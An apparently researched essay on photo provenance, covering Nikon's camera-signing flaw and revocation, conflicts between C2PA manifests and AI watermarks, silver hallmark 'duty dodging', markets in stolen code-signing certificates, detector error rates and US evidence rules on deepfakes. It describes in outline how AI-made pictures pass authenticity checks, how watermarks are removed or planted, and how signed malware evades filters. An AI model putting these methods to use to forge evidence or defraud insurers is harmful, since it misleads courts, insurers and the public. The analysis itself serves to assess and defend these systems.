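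Revoking the certificates did not stop false signatures from working. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which deleted the certificate. Public verification tools also kept accepting the pictures because, by default, they didn't check whether the issuer had revoked the certificate. When Horshack forced a tool to make that check, his pictures failed it. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic, which Nikon couldn't do itself.

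Nikon has still not restored the service. It remained off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released the next firmware for the camera in October 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for exposure and autofocus but doesn't mention authenticity. On 2 December, 15 months after Nikon suspended the service, Stout wrote that it had "yet to return".

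heise online thinks that few people can have misused the flaw, since hardly anyone used the standard and the extent of the problem took weeks to emerge. The outcome could have been different if insurers had been paying on these signatures. A Z6III cost $2,697 at the time, so a single false claim for $4,000 would have more than paid for one, and someone who filed 50 such claims would have spent $54 on equipment for each. If every camera had its own certificate, however, an insurer could link the 50 claims to each other, and the fraudster's chance of being caught would rise with every claim. The same link would let a government connect a journalist's anonymous pictures.

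### Keys and software inside the device

In a Microsoft report, Young and colleagues describe an attack on camera signatures that they call "AI Faked as Authentic". Someone makes a picture with AI, removes its labels, and signs it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from another person's device, much as thieves have used certificates stolen from software companies. If the owner has reported the theft and the checking tool's list of signers is up to date, the tool can refuse to show a result or warn of low security. If nobody has noticed the theft, even a careful tool will show the picture as captured by a camera.

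Young and colleagues conclude that results from a conventional offline device, such as a camera without a connection, can't give high confidence. They want makers to put signing inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that neither the owner nor other programs can read or alter. They distinguish cheap compact cameras from expensive press models, which may already have this protection. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it stands to gain from its preference for signing on servers, but the argument about who controls the machine doesn't depend on that interest.

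A camera has to protect both the signing key and the path a picture takes to the signing software. Nikon's failure was on that path. Its key was never exposed, and storing it more securely would not have helped, because the camera's normal software requested the signature. Similarly, Leica's dedicated chip can keep a key secret, but by itself it can't establish that the picture it receives came from the lens.

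Flaws can also occur in software that many companies share. In July 2026 Adobe disclosed one in the open-source software for writing and reading Content Credentials. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48295* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and explains that it could have let an attacker read sensitive information. A fix was available when the flaw became public, but each company that builds on the software still has to install it.

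C2PA addresses these differences by including an assurance level in each signing certificate. Google's Pixel Camera app holds Level 2, the higher of the two current levels, which among mobile apps was possible only on Android. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) nevertheless shows an AI-made picture that a public checking tool identifies as an unedited photograph from that app, and a video that YouTube labeled as captured with a camera. Buchanan had reported the underlying weaknesses to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier, and argues that existing Android phones can't realistically be repaired.

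His title covers every camera that uses the standard, but his evidence concerns Android phones. Dedicated cameras have different software and may have different weak points. Still, he chose the Pixel app because it had the best rating, and its failure limits what an insurer can learn from the rating. The rating describes the protection that C2PA examined when it approved the product, so it can't account for a weakness found later.

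Most viewers never see the level. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that guidance on how to display it did not yet exist, and that each platform might choose differently. A platform that hid pictures with the lower level would exclude some fakes, but also genuine pictures from people who can't afford a better device. From 2027, California's law will require large platforms to show provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, and the researchers warn that the wording could cover unsigned Exif fields. A picture with an invented date might then get much the same notice as a signed one.

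A person who controls a computer can intercept and change the result of a signature check run on it, so a claims handler shouldn't accept a policyholder's own screen as proof that a signature is valid. The insurer needs to get the file and check it on its own system.

Despite their doubts, Young and colleagues don't want signing restricted to connected devices. Some of the people who most need to prove what they saw work where the internet is slow, cut off or dangerous to use. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building capture tools about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Gregory, who was involved, welcomes Apple's feature, which signs pixel data at capture so that people can verify what the sensor recorded. If the feature works,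 it would help with pictures that a phone's AI zoom distorts, because the signed data would show what the zoom started from.

### Photographs of a screen

In Katz's example, someone points a signing camera at a deepfake, which requires no stolen key or faulty software. Everything in the manifest can be accurate, including the device, time and place, even though the picture shows an event that never happened.

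heise online considers this danger overrated. A signed photograph also records who took it, when and where, and an unknown person's picture of the American president, taken from a monitor in a provincial town, would convince nobody. A known agency photographer's picture from outside the White House would. The argument works for news, where editors know their photographers and a famous subject has to be in a particular place. It fails for insurance. A policyholder who displays a generated picture of a flooded cellar and photographs it at home will have the right name, date and location on the file, because the claim is about that house.

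To detect photographs of a screen, Sony's cameras record how far away different parts of the scene are at the moment of exposure. The walls of a real cellar are at different distances from the camera, while a picture of a cellar on a monitor is flat. Sony says its system can therefore verify that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject. Stout adds that the system may be unable to reach a result in some conditions.

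Those undecided cases would be a problem for anyone who paid claims based on the result. Suppose an insurer receives 900 genuine photographs and 20 photographs of screens, and the depth check rejects all 20 but can't decide about 10% of the genuine ones. If the insurer refuses undecided pictures, it turns down 90 honest claims along with the 20 false ones. If it pays them, fraudsters have a reason to aim for an undecided result. The check is probably most useful for choosing which cellars to inspect in person, since the insurer could send someone to those 90 instead of having to consider all 920.

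Depth data can't expose a false claim about a real scene. A driver can photograph a neighbour's dented car, and the signature, date and depth data will all be correct. Sony acknowledges in a footnote that its service "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". As fabricated pictures become harder to sign, some fraud will probably move to staged scenes and false descriptions, which take more effort than generating an image. Insurers have investigated such fraud since long before AI.

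### Withdrawing a certificate

Revocation is the remedy for a stolen key or a faulty camera, but its rules suit theft better. In security guidance for version 2.0 of its specification, C2PA says an issuer can limit a revocation to signatures with certain time-stamps. If a thief took a key on 1 June, for example, the issuer can reject signatures from that date onwards and keep the earlier ones valid.

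Nikon could not choose a date before which every signature was safe to trust, because the flaw had existed since the first version of the service. If early users had signed 20,000 genuine pictures and Horshack had signed five false ones, then on the day Nikon revoked the certificates, a signature would still have been excellent evidence that a picture was genuine. But the flaw was public by then, and Nikon couldn't know how many camera owners would start to exploit it. Leaving the certificates in force would have let the share of signed pictures that were false keep growing.

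Blanket revocation therefore takes proof away from honest users. If a photographer had signed a picture of a factory's waste pipe in the first week, it would now fail a strict check, and the factory's owner could cite that failure without having touched the file. A failed signature may look worse to a stranger than no signature, because it suggests tampering. Nikon's email made clear that the company was at fault, but the email won't accompany the picture.

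Revocation also works only if the maker withdraws the certificate, the camera learns of the withdrawal, and every checking tool looks it up. An offline camera can't learn of it, which is a particular problem in places where offline signing is most useful. heise online compares the system with the certificates behind the padlock symbol in a web browser, and doubts that the standard's designers ever planned for a global recall. C2PA's January 2026 specification requires that a certificate be unrevoked at the time of signing, but the rule protects people only if checking tools apply it.

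A web report hosted by the camera maker, such as Sony's, avoids some of these problems. Sony could in principle correct or withdraw a report after finding a flaw, and anyone who followed the link would see the change, though a client who had saved a screenshot would not. But the photographer's proof then depends on Sony continuing to run the service, and Nikon has shown how quickly a maker can switch one off.

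### A manifest and a watermark that disagree

The Nikon camera signed an AI-made picture because it had no way to detect that the picture was AI-made. Some AI pictures carry an invisible watermark that identifies them as AI-made, and a checking tool could compare it with the manifest. Currently, the watermark check and the manifest check are independent.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with one AI model, added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, and attached valid manifests that recorded only a human edit, not the AI origin. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public tool displayed such a picture as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. When the same picture had an accurate manifest, the tool identified it as AI-generated. According to the paper, the C2PA specification doesn't require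 signers to declare that AI made an item, or editing software to look for a watermark before signing.

They then built a joint check, which reads the manifest and the watermark and reports a contradiction if the watermark indicates AI and the manifest does not. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly. The files were seven versions of the same 500 pictures:

- 500 had neither a watermark nor a manifest.
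- 500 had a watermark and no manifest.
- 500 had a watermark and a manifest that disclosed AI.
- 500 had a watermark and a manifest that concealed AI.
- 1,500 were like the previous group, but the researchers had compressed or cropped them, or imitated the effect of a screenshot, before signing.

The perfect score depends on a strong watermark. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits, and the detector counted the mark as present if at least 75% of them matched. After cropping or a simulated screenshot, about 90% of the bits still matched in the worst-affected picture, compared with half on average in unmarked pictures. Almost any sensible threshold would have worked with a gap that wide.

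The conditions were also favourable because Nemecek and colleagues used one image generator and one watermark, and controlled both the signing and the detection. They signed with certificates they had issued themselves, so the public tool showed a warning about an unrecognised issuer. They suggest that ordinary editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop could produce the contradiction, and expect the warning to disappear with a commercially trusted certificate. They didn't test with such a certificate or on social networks, which may apply their own checks.

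The false manifests also recorded a weaker claim than a camera signature does: that someone had edited a picture in a photo editor, not that a camera had captured it. An insurer that required a camera signature at the start of the file's history would have rejected them all without checking for a watermark.

A bigger gap is that someone could remove the watermark before signing the image. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this leaves one of the two signals missing. But genuine camera photographs have no AI watermark either, so its absence wouldn't look suspicious, and the joint check would group the picture with authentic signed work. The researchers concede that a weak watermark would have the same effect, and call that outcome arguably more dangerous than the contradiction. Researchers can already remove most image watermarks, so the check would miss many determined people, though it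 would still catch careless ones.

The joint check can also cast suspicion on honest people, because a contradiction between the two labels doesn't show which one is misleading. None of the 3,500 files was a real photograph, so they can't show how often this happens. Suppose a picture agency checks 10,000 signed files. Twenty are AI-made and have manifests that conceal it. Another 200 are real photographs that someone sharpened with an AI tool, which left a watermark that the next program didn't record. The joint check flags all 220 and labels each an "authenticated fake", but only 9% are AI-made. The flag is an easy and useful way to pick files for a person to review. A platform that withheld payment on the flag alone would mostly be penalizing photographers whose software failed to record a watermark.

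Nemecek and colleagues also propose that the specification require signing software to look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. That would prevent many false manifests and record the sharpening tool correctly. However, every editing program would need detectors for every company's watermark, and wide access to detectors helps forgers. Also, if a rival planted a watermark in a genuine photograph, the photographer's own signed manifest would carry an AI label.

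### What one failure does to a scheme

After the Nikon flaw, a heise online column argued that the whole seal of authenticity had lost credibility. Everyone who relies on a signed picture has to trust the camera, and if the camera's signature is unreliable, secure later steps can't make up for it. The column also noted that security is a process and that every system has loopholes, but said the companies behind the standard could have found this one by testing each other's firmware before release.

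Nikon's own scheme fits the gloomier reading, since it has been off for 15 months, far longer than it ran. The wider standard doesn't fit it, because Canon launched its newsroom system eight months after the Nikon flaw became public, Apple announced signing on its new phone, and Sony opened its service to individuals in December. These decisions show that makers still expect demand, but not that people trust the signatures. California will require signing by default in new devices from 2028, so makers would need the technology even if picture editors had stopped believing in it. Nobody seems to have measured whether editors still do.

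Disclosure fixes a flaw only once every party that has to act on it has done so. After Horshack published the flaw, Nikon suspended the service within about a day and withdrew the certificates within weeks, which supports those who expect the system to mature through disclosure and revocation. Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could" to address it. But the checking tools, which no single company controls, went on accepting the pictures. A year later, Buchanan followed the normal practice of reporting weaknesses privately and waiting, and his AI-made picture still passed a public check when he published.

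Horshack and Buchanan gained attention by publishing the flaws they found. If insurers paid €3,000 on each signed photograph and a flaw worked for 40 claims before anyone noticed, a finder who kept quiet could make €120,000. Higher stakes therefore attract more people to look for flaws and give them less reason to report what they find. The best time to discover how signatures fail is while they are worth little, which is a reason to test cameras in public before any payment depends on them.

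An insurer that starts paying claims based on camera signatures can also limit its losses from flaws discovered later by keeping the original signed files. Whenever a camera maker revokes certificates, the insurer can recheck those files and reopen the claims that no longer pass. Honest policyholders with the same camera model would fail that check too, so the insurer would need other evidence about the claimed damage before asking for its money back.

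## Earlier marks that carried money: silver hallmarks and software certificates

No one knows yet how people will respond once money has depended on camera signatures and AI labels for decades, but silver hallmarks and software-signing certificates have longer records. Both mainly protect their bearer, so the four predictions about who gains from tampering imply that bearers will forge them, move them from one item to another or get them falsely issued. From 1720 to 1758, British silversmiths also owed tax on hallmarked silver, which gave them a reason to avoid the mark, much as creators have a reason to avoid AI labels.

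### Silversmiths and the duty of 1720

A hallmark is a group of small stamps that an assay office strikes into a piece of silver or gold after testing the metal's purity. The *Plate Duty Act 1719* repeated an older rule that, with a few exceptions, nobody could sell silver plate (objects made of silver) until an office had tested and marked it. The Act also required makers to pay a duty of sixpence per troy ounce (about 31 grams), from 1 June 1720, on all new British plate that had to be marked.

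The duty of sixpence an ounce was a small part of the price but large compared with the silversmith's charge for the work. Anthony Dove's article on plate duty in *Silver Studies* (2007) analyses a March 1721 inventory entry for silver that presumably came from the London silversmith Paul de Lamerie. Dove calculates that the silver weighed 185 ounces, so the duty was £4 12s 6d (there were 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound). The metal cost about £53 and the workmanship £17, so the duty was 6% of the bill and equalled 27% of the charge for the work.

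Silversmiths sent the excise office a list of their newly hallmarked wares, and officers came to weigh the pieces and gave the maker up to six weeks to pay the duty. According to David McKinley's *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"*, some makers therefore avoided the tax by not having their silver hallmarked. De Lamerie left some of his plate unmarked. Others struck their own maker's mark several times, so that a customer might mistake the row of stamps for a hallmark. The most common fraud was to cut genuine hallmarks out of an old or small piece and solder them into a new one. Collectors call the results "duty dodgers".

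Suppose a maker had a two-ounce dish hallmarked, paid a shilling in duty, and moved the dish's marks to a 30-ounce coffee pot. The duty on the pot would have been 15 shillings, so the maker saved 14. Reusing marks from a piece made before the tax would have saved all 15.

Some makers forged the marks instead. They heated a soft metal, pressed it into genuine hallmarks and used the result as a punch. *Antique Silver and the Law*, a guide for dealers from the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office in London, dates these punches to about 1730–1750 and links many of the pieces struck with them to one maker, Edward Feline. His maker's mark on those pieces is much sharper than the forged hallmarks, because he could legally own a punch for it.

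The timing of the soft punches fits a response to the tax, but the timing of some other odd marks does not. Dove dates most of the pieces with repeated maker's marks, by their style, to about 1760–1780, when there was no duty to avoid. He suggests that makers were replacing damaged articles from a set and saving the cost of assay. The Assay Office attributes hallmarks transplanted into a piece from 1720–1758 to duty dodgers, but Dove thinks they usually indicate a fake. He thinks duty dodgers more often had a small piece of silver marked and put the whole piece into a larger object. If Dove is right, counting every silver object with suspicious marks would overestimate the effect of the tax.

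### Heavier penalties and a lighter tax

McKinley gives the penalty for moving marks as a fine of £500, and later transportation to a penal colony. The fine should have deterred a maker who stood to save 14 shillings if the chance of paying it exceeded about one in 700. But McKinley describes the practice as fairly widespread, which suggests that makers thought the chance was tiny. Prosecutions could also fail. In 1742 the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild that runs the assay office, had the silversmith Edward Aldridge tried for counterfeiting marks. Koopman's *Edward Aldridge I*, a dealer's biography, reports that the jury acquitted him against the opinion of the court. Aldridge registered another mark in 1753.

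The Company also tried to make fraud easier to detect. It set up a committee, which included de Lamerie, to draft what became the Plate Offences Act of 1739. Under the Act, all goldsmiths had to destroy their old marks and register new ones in a different style of lettering. In July 1739 the Company gave its own punches new outlines, which it used until 1756. McKinley describes a coffee pot whose date letter has the old outline and whose lion and leopard have the new one, which shows that the pot is a duty dodger.

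The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking* records that counterfeiting hallmarks became a felony punishable by death in 1757 (31 Geo. II c. 32). McKinley's *The Duty and Exportation Marks on English Silver Plate* cites the same statute as abolishing the duty on silver, which ended on 1 June 1758. In the rule V > c + qF, Parliament raised the penalty, F, to its maximum and removed the tax saving from V in one Act. A later decline in duty dodging therefore wouldn't show that the death penalty worked, because there was no longer any duty to dodge.

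A licence fee of £2 a year replaced the duty, and Parliament raised it to £5 the following year. A silversmith who marked 1,000 ounces a year had owed £25 in duty and now owed only the fee. Anyone who marked fewer than 80 ounces a year paid more than before, and the increase raised that threshold to 200 ounces. The fee didn't depend on how much silver a person sold, so keeping a piece away from the assay office saved no tax. A dishonest trader could still operate without a licence, but that didn't require a false hallmark. The same approach would work for AI labels if a platform charged accounts a flat fee instead of paying less for each labelled video, though small creators would bear more of the cost.

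The duty returned in December 1784 at the same rate for silver, with eight shillings an ounce for gold. This time the assay office collected the money before it marked the piece, and struck the sovereign's head beside the hallmark to show that the duty had been paid. The second duty lasted until 1890, almost three times as long as the first, and its rate rose in 1797, 1804 and 1815. Yet the Assay Office associates duty dodging with the first period and attributes transposed marks from other periods mainly to people deceiving buyers. This is some evidence that enforcement can limit tampering even while V stays high, but it doesn't show which measure mattered, because the penalties, the method of collection and the marking machinery had all changed by then.

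Ireland's *Plate Assay (Ireland) Act, 1807* made it a felony, punishable by seven years' transportation, to forge a mark, move one from one piece to another, or cut one out intending to move it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not punish removing a mark or moving it.

Exporters could reclaim the first duty, so the marks on a piece also served as evidence for a refund. From 1739 exporters could not get refunds on plate made seven or more years earlier, and Dove wonders how customs officers could have dated it. In 1784 the assay offices began stamping a figure of Britannia on exported plate to show that the exporter had received the refund. Silversmiths complained that the stamp damaged finished goods, and Parliament withdrew it within eight months. A "secret mark" to stop anybody from claiming twice then appears in the London office's records.

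### Making the assay office answer for its marks

A dishonest or careless assay office could do more damage than a forger, because it could put genuine marks on substandard silver. Parliament therefore penalised the issuer as well as the silversmith. From 1478 the Goldsmiths' Company was liable whenever its official, the Touch Warden, passed substandard metal. The Company responded by employing a professional assayer and adding to the hallmark a letter that changed every year. The letter was meant to identify the warden responsible, though collectors now use it to date silver.

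Later laws kept the issuer liable. The *Standard of Silver Plate, etc. Act 1696* set a penalty for the Company if it approved plate below the legal standard. Under the *Gold and Silver Wares Act, 1854*, an assay company forfeited £20 each time its staff put a higher standard's mark on lower-standard gold. Ireland's *Plate Assay Act, 1783* required the assay offices to keep their punches in a box with two locks, give the keys to different officials, and take the punches out only when both were present. Companies that hold valuable signing keys also need to prevent any one employee from using them alone.

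The European code on marking AI content has no fixed penalty per false mark. Such a penalty would give companies a reason to tie watermarks to the content of each picture, but it might also give them a reason to deny that any particular mark was false.

### Forged hallmarks after the tax

Abolishing one consequence of a mark removes only the motive for forgery that depended on it. Hallmarks also date a piece and identify its maker, and collectors pay for both. The Assay Office describes fakes from the second half of the 20th century, marked with skilfully cut steel punches, that sold for tens of thousands of pounds. Some fake early spoons were so hard to detect that they affected the whole spoon market. The office expects most fakers to take shortcuts because, beyond some point, perfecting a fake costs more than the fake brings in.

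In 2008 a man was sentenced to three years in prison for faking 39 pieces of antique silver, according to the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office. He had forged punches and turned spoons into more valuable forks. Truman (2009) describes a fake bosun's call, a whistle used on ships, with a hallmark of the celebrated maker Paul Storr taken from a dessert knife. Truman suggests that the forgers of such pieces thought their low value would help them escape detection. A forger may therefore prefer to fake many cheap items rather than one valuable item, which buyers would examine more closely.

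The Company's Antique Plate Committee still examines suspect silver with X-rays and alloy tests. If it finds transposed marks, the office usually cancels them, even when the fraud is more than 250 years old and the present owner is innocent. Because the committee judges one object at a time, genuine pieces by the same maker keep their marks. Nikon could not make case-by-case judgments like these when it revoked every certificate for its cameras.

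### A market in software certificates

A software developer signs a program much as a camera signs a photograph, using a certificate issued to a named company. The operating system checks the signature before running the program, and may warn the user or refuse to run it if there is none. A valid signature therefore helps criminals install malware (malicious software).

*Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025) explains that Microsoft's signing format, Authenticode, shows whether anyone changed a program after signing, but not its provenance. As with photographs, a time-stamped signature stays valid after its certificate expires, even if a thief made the signature, unless the issuer revokes the certificate.

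Criminals can steal a certificate from a software company or obtain one under a false identity. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in Windows certificates, concluded that by 2017 malware authors mainly bought certificates from specialist vendors rather than stealing them or applying for them directly. It found that demand was growing partly because buyers wanted to get past SmartScreen, the Windows filter that warns people about unfamiliar programs. By making a good signature more useful to honest developers, Microsoft also made it more useful to criminals, and so helped create a market for false labels.

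The study cites an article headlined "Software code signing certificates worth more than guns on the dark web". The comparison indicates that the certificates were valuable, but a vendor's asking price does not prove that anyone paid it.

How much a criminal will pay for a certificate depends on how long it works. Suppose a valid signature adds €300 a day to the income from a piece of malware. The certificate is worth up to €6,000 to the buyer if the issuer revokes it after 20 days, but at most €900 if the issuer revokes it after three. In the second case, a vendor who spends €1,000 obtaining each certificate will lose money. Faster revocation can therefore reduce the trade even without arrests.

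*MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of malware for Apple's Mac computers, shows how to measure that delay. The delay runs from the time-stamp, which records when somebody signed the program, to Apple's revocation date, which indicates roughly when Apple discovered the abuse. Several signed samples had triggered more than one scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, before Apple revoked their certificates. Until then, the criminals kept the benefit of a trusted signature. The measure probably underestimates the delay, because a certificate whose abuse nobody has discovered has no revocation date to include in the average.

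Revocation is simplest when a certificate belongs to an impostor, because no honest user depends on it and the issuer can reject every signature made with it. When a certificate is stolen, as when a camera key is stolen, the issuer has to work out when the theft happened so that the victim's earlier signatures stay valid. Stricter checks on applicants make impostors' certificates more expensive but do little against theft.

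### Where the comparison with AI labels fails

Tampering with silver takes work on every object. A silversmith who wanted to make 200 duty dodgers needed 200 sets of genuine marks and had to solder each one into place. A fraudster with a working signing key can sign two million files with almost the same effort as 200, and anyone can copy a signed file for free. The penalties that limited duty dodging may therefore be too weak for digital labels, unless the chance of detection rises with the number of files.

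An assay office also tests each object, or samples from a batch, before marking it, and anyone who doubts the result can test the metal again centuries later. Nobody inspects each file before a camera or AI system labels it, and no equivalent test can show whether AI made a picture. Software certificates are closer to AI labels, because the issuer checks the applicant and not every program the applicant later signs. An investigator can still settle whether a suspicious program is malicious by running it and seeing whether it steals passwords, but examining a photograph rarely settles whether the event in it happened.

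A missing hallmark was also more suspicious than a missing provenance label is, because new silver needed one before anyone could sell it. Most pictures have no label, and their owners have broken no rule, so a creator who leaves a label off is much safer than de Lamerie was when he sold unmarked plate.

Neither history tests the two predictions about opponents. The records describe silversmiths who evaded tax, forgers who deceived collectors and criminals who bought certificates, but no rival who cut the hallmarks out of a competitor's teapot or planted false ones in it. Such a rival would have had to take the teapot, damage it and return it unnoticed. A photographer's opponent needs only a copy of the photograph, so the lack of such cases in the silver trade is weak evidence that photographers are safe.

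## How much a label should count in a dispute

An assay office can settle a dispute about a silver spoon by testing the metal, but a court, insurer, school or platform usually has no comparable test for where an essay or photograph came from. It has to rely on the label, or the lack of one, and any other evidence the two sides can produce.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose people run ten million texts through a detector that flags 80% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. How strongly a flag indicates that AI wrote a text depends on how many of the ten million are AI-written.

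| | 5% of texts are AI-made | 0.5% of texts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made texts | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2.3% | 19.9% |
| Share of unflagged texts that are AI-made | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The detector works equally well in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote a text by 800, but the odds start at 1 to 19 in one column and 1 to 199 in the other. The company that makes the detector can measure its error rates, but only the school or publisher can estimate how many of its own texts are AI-made, and few have tried.

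A flag is much stronger evidence when there are independent grounds for suspicion. If a teacher checks only essays that already seem out of character for the student, and half of those are AI-written, about one flag in 800 is wrong. This applies only if the suspicion came before the flag.

Repeated checks make it more likely that an honest student is flagged at least once. An honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag, so a university with 10,000 honest students would wrongly flag about 390 of them. If it waited for a second flag before acting, it would wrongly accuse about eight. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a student who writes in Portuguese and has AI translate every essay would be flagged each time, so a second flag would add no new evidence. Such cases are part of why Anthropic calls a mark from its own system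 less than fully conclusive.

### Who pays for a wrong conclusion

How sure a decision-maker should be depends on the harm each mistake does. Let W be the harm of acting on a wrong label, M the harm of ignoring a correct one, and p the probability that the label is correct. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − p)W is smaller than pM, which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

A school that considers expelling an honest student 49 times as bad as missing a cheat should be 98% sure a student cheated before it expels them. A flag doesn't provide that much certainty in either column of the table. But if the school only asks the student to talk about the essay for ten minutes, doing that to an honest student might be a fifth as bad as missing a cheat. The school then needs to be only 17% sure, so the same flag can justify the conversation.

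The rule works only if the decision-maker counts harm to other people. An insurer that wrongly refuses a €4,000 claim keeps the money, and the policyholder bears the loss. Suppose that policyholders who complain always recover the claim plus €4,000 in compensation. If everyone who was wrongly refused complained, the insurer would save money by refusing only claims it thought more likely fraudulent than not. If one in four complained, a wrong refusal would cost it €2,000 on average, which is less than paying the claim, so it would save money by refusing even claims it believed to be honest. Whoever attaches a consequence to a label should therefore also pay for the check that confirms it, and should make appeals free and easy.

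### Labels that are present, missing or contradicted

An AI mark is good evidence that a particular company's tool handled a file, but much weaker evidence about what the picture shows. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, showed Google's Gemini a picture of President Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's response was that Grimace had been added to a real photograph, but Google's own AI had made the whole picture.

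A missing mark is weaker evidence still, because even the checking site that Google opened in October 2026 recognises marks only from tools by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

Results can also contradict each other. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about an image from the White House. Gemini's first answer was that the SynthID watermark showed Google's AI had made the image, but it later answered that SynthID showed the opposite. Google asked for the exact question, which the reporters had not kept, so nobody could repeat the test. Anyone who plans to rely on a result should save the file, the question and the answer. The signed detector reports that the European code requires would do most of this automatically.

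In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had reported that five images shared by politicians were made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The update suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault, though politicians have reason to deny using AI. The detector could also have been right and the denials sincere, because, as Young and colleagues point out, some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

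When a file's manifest and watermark conflict, a court or platform can reasonably conclude that one of them is incomplete or false, and ask for the original file.

### How American courts would treat a label

A party who offers a photograph in a US federal court must authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. A witness's testimony that "I took this picture" is usually enough. A photographer could also rely on a camera signature under Rule 901(b)(9), which covers systems that produce accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person's written certificate about the system in place of a witness.

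Passing this test doesn't make a label reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that an opponent can still object that certified computer output is wrong. The Nikon camera did produce the signature on the AI-generated pug image, but the signature certified something false.

The committee has spent three years considering whether AI requires new rules. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply to AI output that a party presents without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The original draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators considered too broad. The May 2026 revision covers "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system,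 and requires notice to the other side.

The revised rule would probably cover a watermark detector's result, because the draft's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions. It probably wouldn't cover a signature check, which is a fixed calculation. A detector that only its maker could use would have difficulty under the rule, because the committee tells judges in its note to consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. The committee also tells them to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances.

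Rule 707 is far from taking effect. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ended in February 2026. On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the revised draft, which would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* listed questions for an October symposium where the committee planned to hear from technology experts. After the symposium, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

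### Shifting the burden of proof

The committee has a working draft of a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it means to keep in reserve. Someone who claims that an item is a deepfake would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. An allegation alone would not trigger an inquiry.

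The draft would make AI labels more useful to opponents of an exhibit. A factory owner who wanted to keep a photograph of a waste pipe out of court could offer a detector's report of an AI watermark, which might be enough to shift the burden. If the photographer still had the original file with a camera signature, that burden would be easy to meet. If only copies survived, the owner might win by planting a watermark or having a copy edited with AI. The words "in part" would also help opponents, because Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. More and more genuine exhibits would then contain some AI editing that an opponent could truthfully point out.

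Once the burden has shifted, the photographer's own testimony would not ordinarily be enough. The committee reasons that a witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. That is sensible for someone who received a recording from a stranger, but harsher on a person who filmed an event themselves on an old phone with nobody else present.

Judges can already stop lawyers from exploiting general doubt about whether evidence is genuine. The committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeal court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. It also cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a court set aside a judgment after a lawyer had argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

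The committee sees no present need for Rule 901(c), because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (about 1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge. OpenAI and Meta have both warned that the problem will grow. The survey can't count deepfakes that nobody challenged, but it suggests that lawyers don't yet routinely dismiss real recordings as fake.

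### Rulings so far

No published ruling appears to have depended on a signed manifest or an invisible watermark. The nearest case involved visible watermarks. *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, describes a rental dispute in Hubei, China, in which a plaintiff's representative submitted AI-generated photographs that still carried the generator's watermarks. The judge rejected the pictures and admonished the representative. Visible marks are easy to remove, so the case mainly shows that labels help courts catch people careless enough to leave them on.

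In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge ended a lawsuit in September 2025 after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos and images. According to eDiscovery Today (2025), the judge suspected nine exhibits on review. Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026), in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, write that the fakes were discovered because the plaintiffs used obsolete technology, and they expect later fakes to be less obvious. They worry as much about courts wrongly dismissing genuine evidence as about courts accepting fakes.

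### Canada's advice to judges

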